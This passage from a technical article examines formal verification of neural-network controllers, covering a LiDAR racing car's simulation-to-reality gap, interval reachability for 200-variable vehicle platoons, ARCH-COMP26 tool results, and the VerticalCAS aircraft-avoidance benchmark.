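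They also write that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of rays, because each ray can add paths. That is true in the worst case, but the one 41-ray result does not show it. The 41-ray controller had no more paths per piece than any of the three 21-ray controllers with the same network size and training algorithm. Instead, each path took about twice as long, roughly in line with the number of rays, and the pieces had to be narrower. The failed runs may have branched much more, but the study gives no path counts for them.

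### Simulation and the real car

Even a finished proof is only as reliable as its model. In real runs, the DDPG controllers completed 54 of 60 safely when most reflective surfaces were covered, but only 22 of 60 when the surfaces were uncovered. The TD3 controllers completed 55 of 60 with the surfaces covered and 54 of 60 with them uncovered.

Ivanov and colleagues tried to reproduce these failures by removing five random rays near the corner in simulation. Waite and colleagues later simulated the same controllers with their learned model of corrupted rays. Four controllers appear in both sets of results:

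| Controller | Safe with five rays missing | Safe with learned noise | Safe real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 24% | 16% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 51% | 88% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 75% | 64% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 83% | 95% | 9 of 10 |

The model that removes random rays was closer to the real results on average, with an error of 14 percentage points compared with 24 for the learned model. Ten real runs per controller are too few to say which model is better. But the learned model was far too optimistic about the second controller, and more computing power would not correct that error in a proof based on it.

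Reproducing the fault did not solve it either. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that coped with missing rays.

### Systems with 200 state variables

The racing car has only four state variables. In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan test their method on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

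The method encloses the reachable set in a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. It replaces the n equations of motion with 2n equations, one for each bound. Each upper bound increases at least as fast as its variable can from any state on that side of the box. Solving the enlarged system once gives a box that contains the reachable set at every moment. For 200 state variables, this takes one simulation with 400 variables, whereas halving the initial set once in every dimension would create 2^200 pieces.

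Boxes can be very loose if the verifier ignores the link between the state and the command. Suppose x changes at the rate x + u, the controller's command is u = −2x, and x lies between −1 and 1. The command can be anything from −2 to 2. If the verifier keeps only this range, it has to allow for u = 2 at x = 1, and the upper bound rises at a rate of 3. Substituting u = −2x gives a rate of −1 at x = 1, so the upper bound falls. Jafarpour and colleagues preserve much of this link by combining linear bounds on the network with bounds on the slopes of the equations of motion.

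These results show that a large number of state variables does not by itself make reachability analysis impractical. But the method avoids the main difficulties of the racing car. The controller receives the state directly, with no camera or LiDAR model in between. The method also requires each activation function to have a slope between 0 and 1, after rescaling if necessary. Sigmoid, tanh and ReLU meet this condition, but a yes-or-no decision does not, because its output jumps.

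### The 2026 competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares verification tools on closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server. Each controller receives the exact state and has at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Only one benchmark has discrete controller outputs. The competition therefore shows what remains difficult without perception and with almost no branching.

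The table gives times in seconds for three of the tools on some of the harder benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unsolved | 67 | 825 |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | unsolved |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unsolved |
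| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved |
| CartPole | 4 | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved |

Training made a large difference to how hard the two navigation controllers were to verify, as it did in the 2019 racing-car study. The controllers have the same size and drive the same robot around the same obstacle, but the developers trained the standard one on individual states and the robust one on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

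On the quadrotor, the choice of method mattered more. CORA represents sets with polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides, and took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to cut the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set one-hundredth as wide in each of its six uncertain dimensions. CORA's settings may matter as well, since its developers tuned them for each benchmark. No tool solved the quadrotor in the comparison that included CLIPPER.

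CartPole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property spans ten seconds, so the proof must cover 500 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps let approximation error build up. CORA could prove the property only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

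Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failures to the safety condition, a nonlinear limit on speed that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Precision is also a problem, since CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably even though simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach proved the property when it halved the range of starting speeds. POLAR-Express, which proved a docking property in earlier tests, did not take part.

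The fourth tool, immrax, comes from the same research group as the 200-variable method and uses related techniques. It verified an adaptive cruise control benchmark in 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.5 to 3.2 seconds for the other tools. However, it models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which can change the result. On a simple pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved the version with fixed intervals safe.

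Progress over the past year was mostly in speed. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, and CORA reached the same verdict on all 23 of its test cases in both years. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the docking problem stayed unsolved.

### The benchmark with discrete outputs

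The exception is VerticalCAS, which tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Every second, it selects one of nine advisories, using a different network for each previous advisory. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of ten steps. The pilot can often respond to an advisory with any of three accelerations. Even if the advisory were known at every step, three choices per step would produce up to 3^10 = 59,049 acceleration sequences.

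None of the tools followed all these choices. The rules let them assume that the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom algorithms even for this version, and CROWN-Reach checked at every step that only one advisory was possible. The starting altitudes covered a range of just four feet, and each of the four starting descent rates was a separate case. With almost all the branching removed, no case took longer than 0.4 seconds.

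| Starting descent rate (feet per second) | Always the middle acceleration | Always the closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

The original property covers every response the pilot might choose, so one unsafe response is enough to disprove it, as it does for the three faster descent rates. For 19.5 feet per second, the two proofs do not cover a pilot who responds differently from one second to the next. The response that brings the aircraft closest is not always the worst choice, because it may trigger a stronger advisory a second later that moves them apart. To prove this case safe, a tool would have to account for all the pilot's choices.
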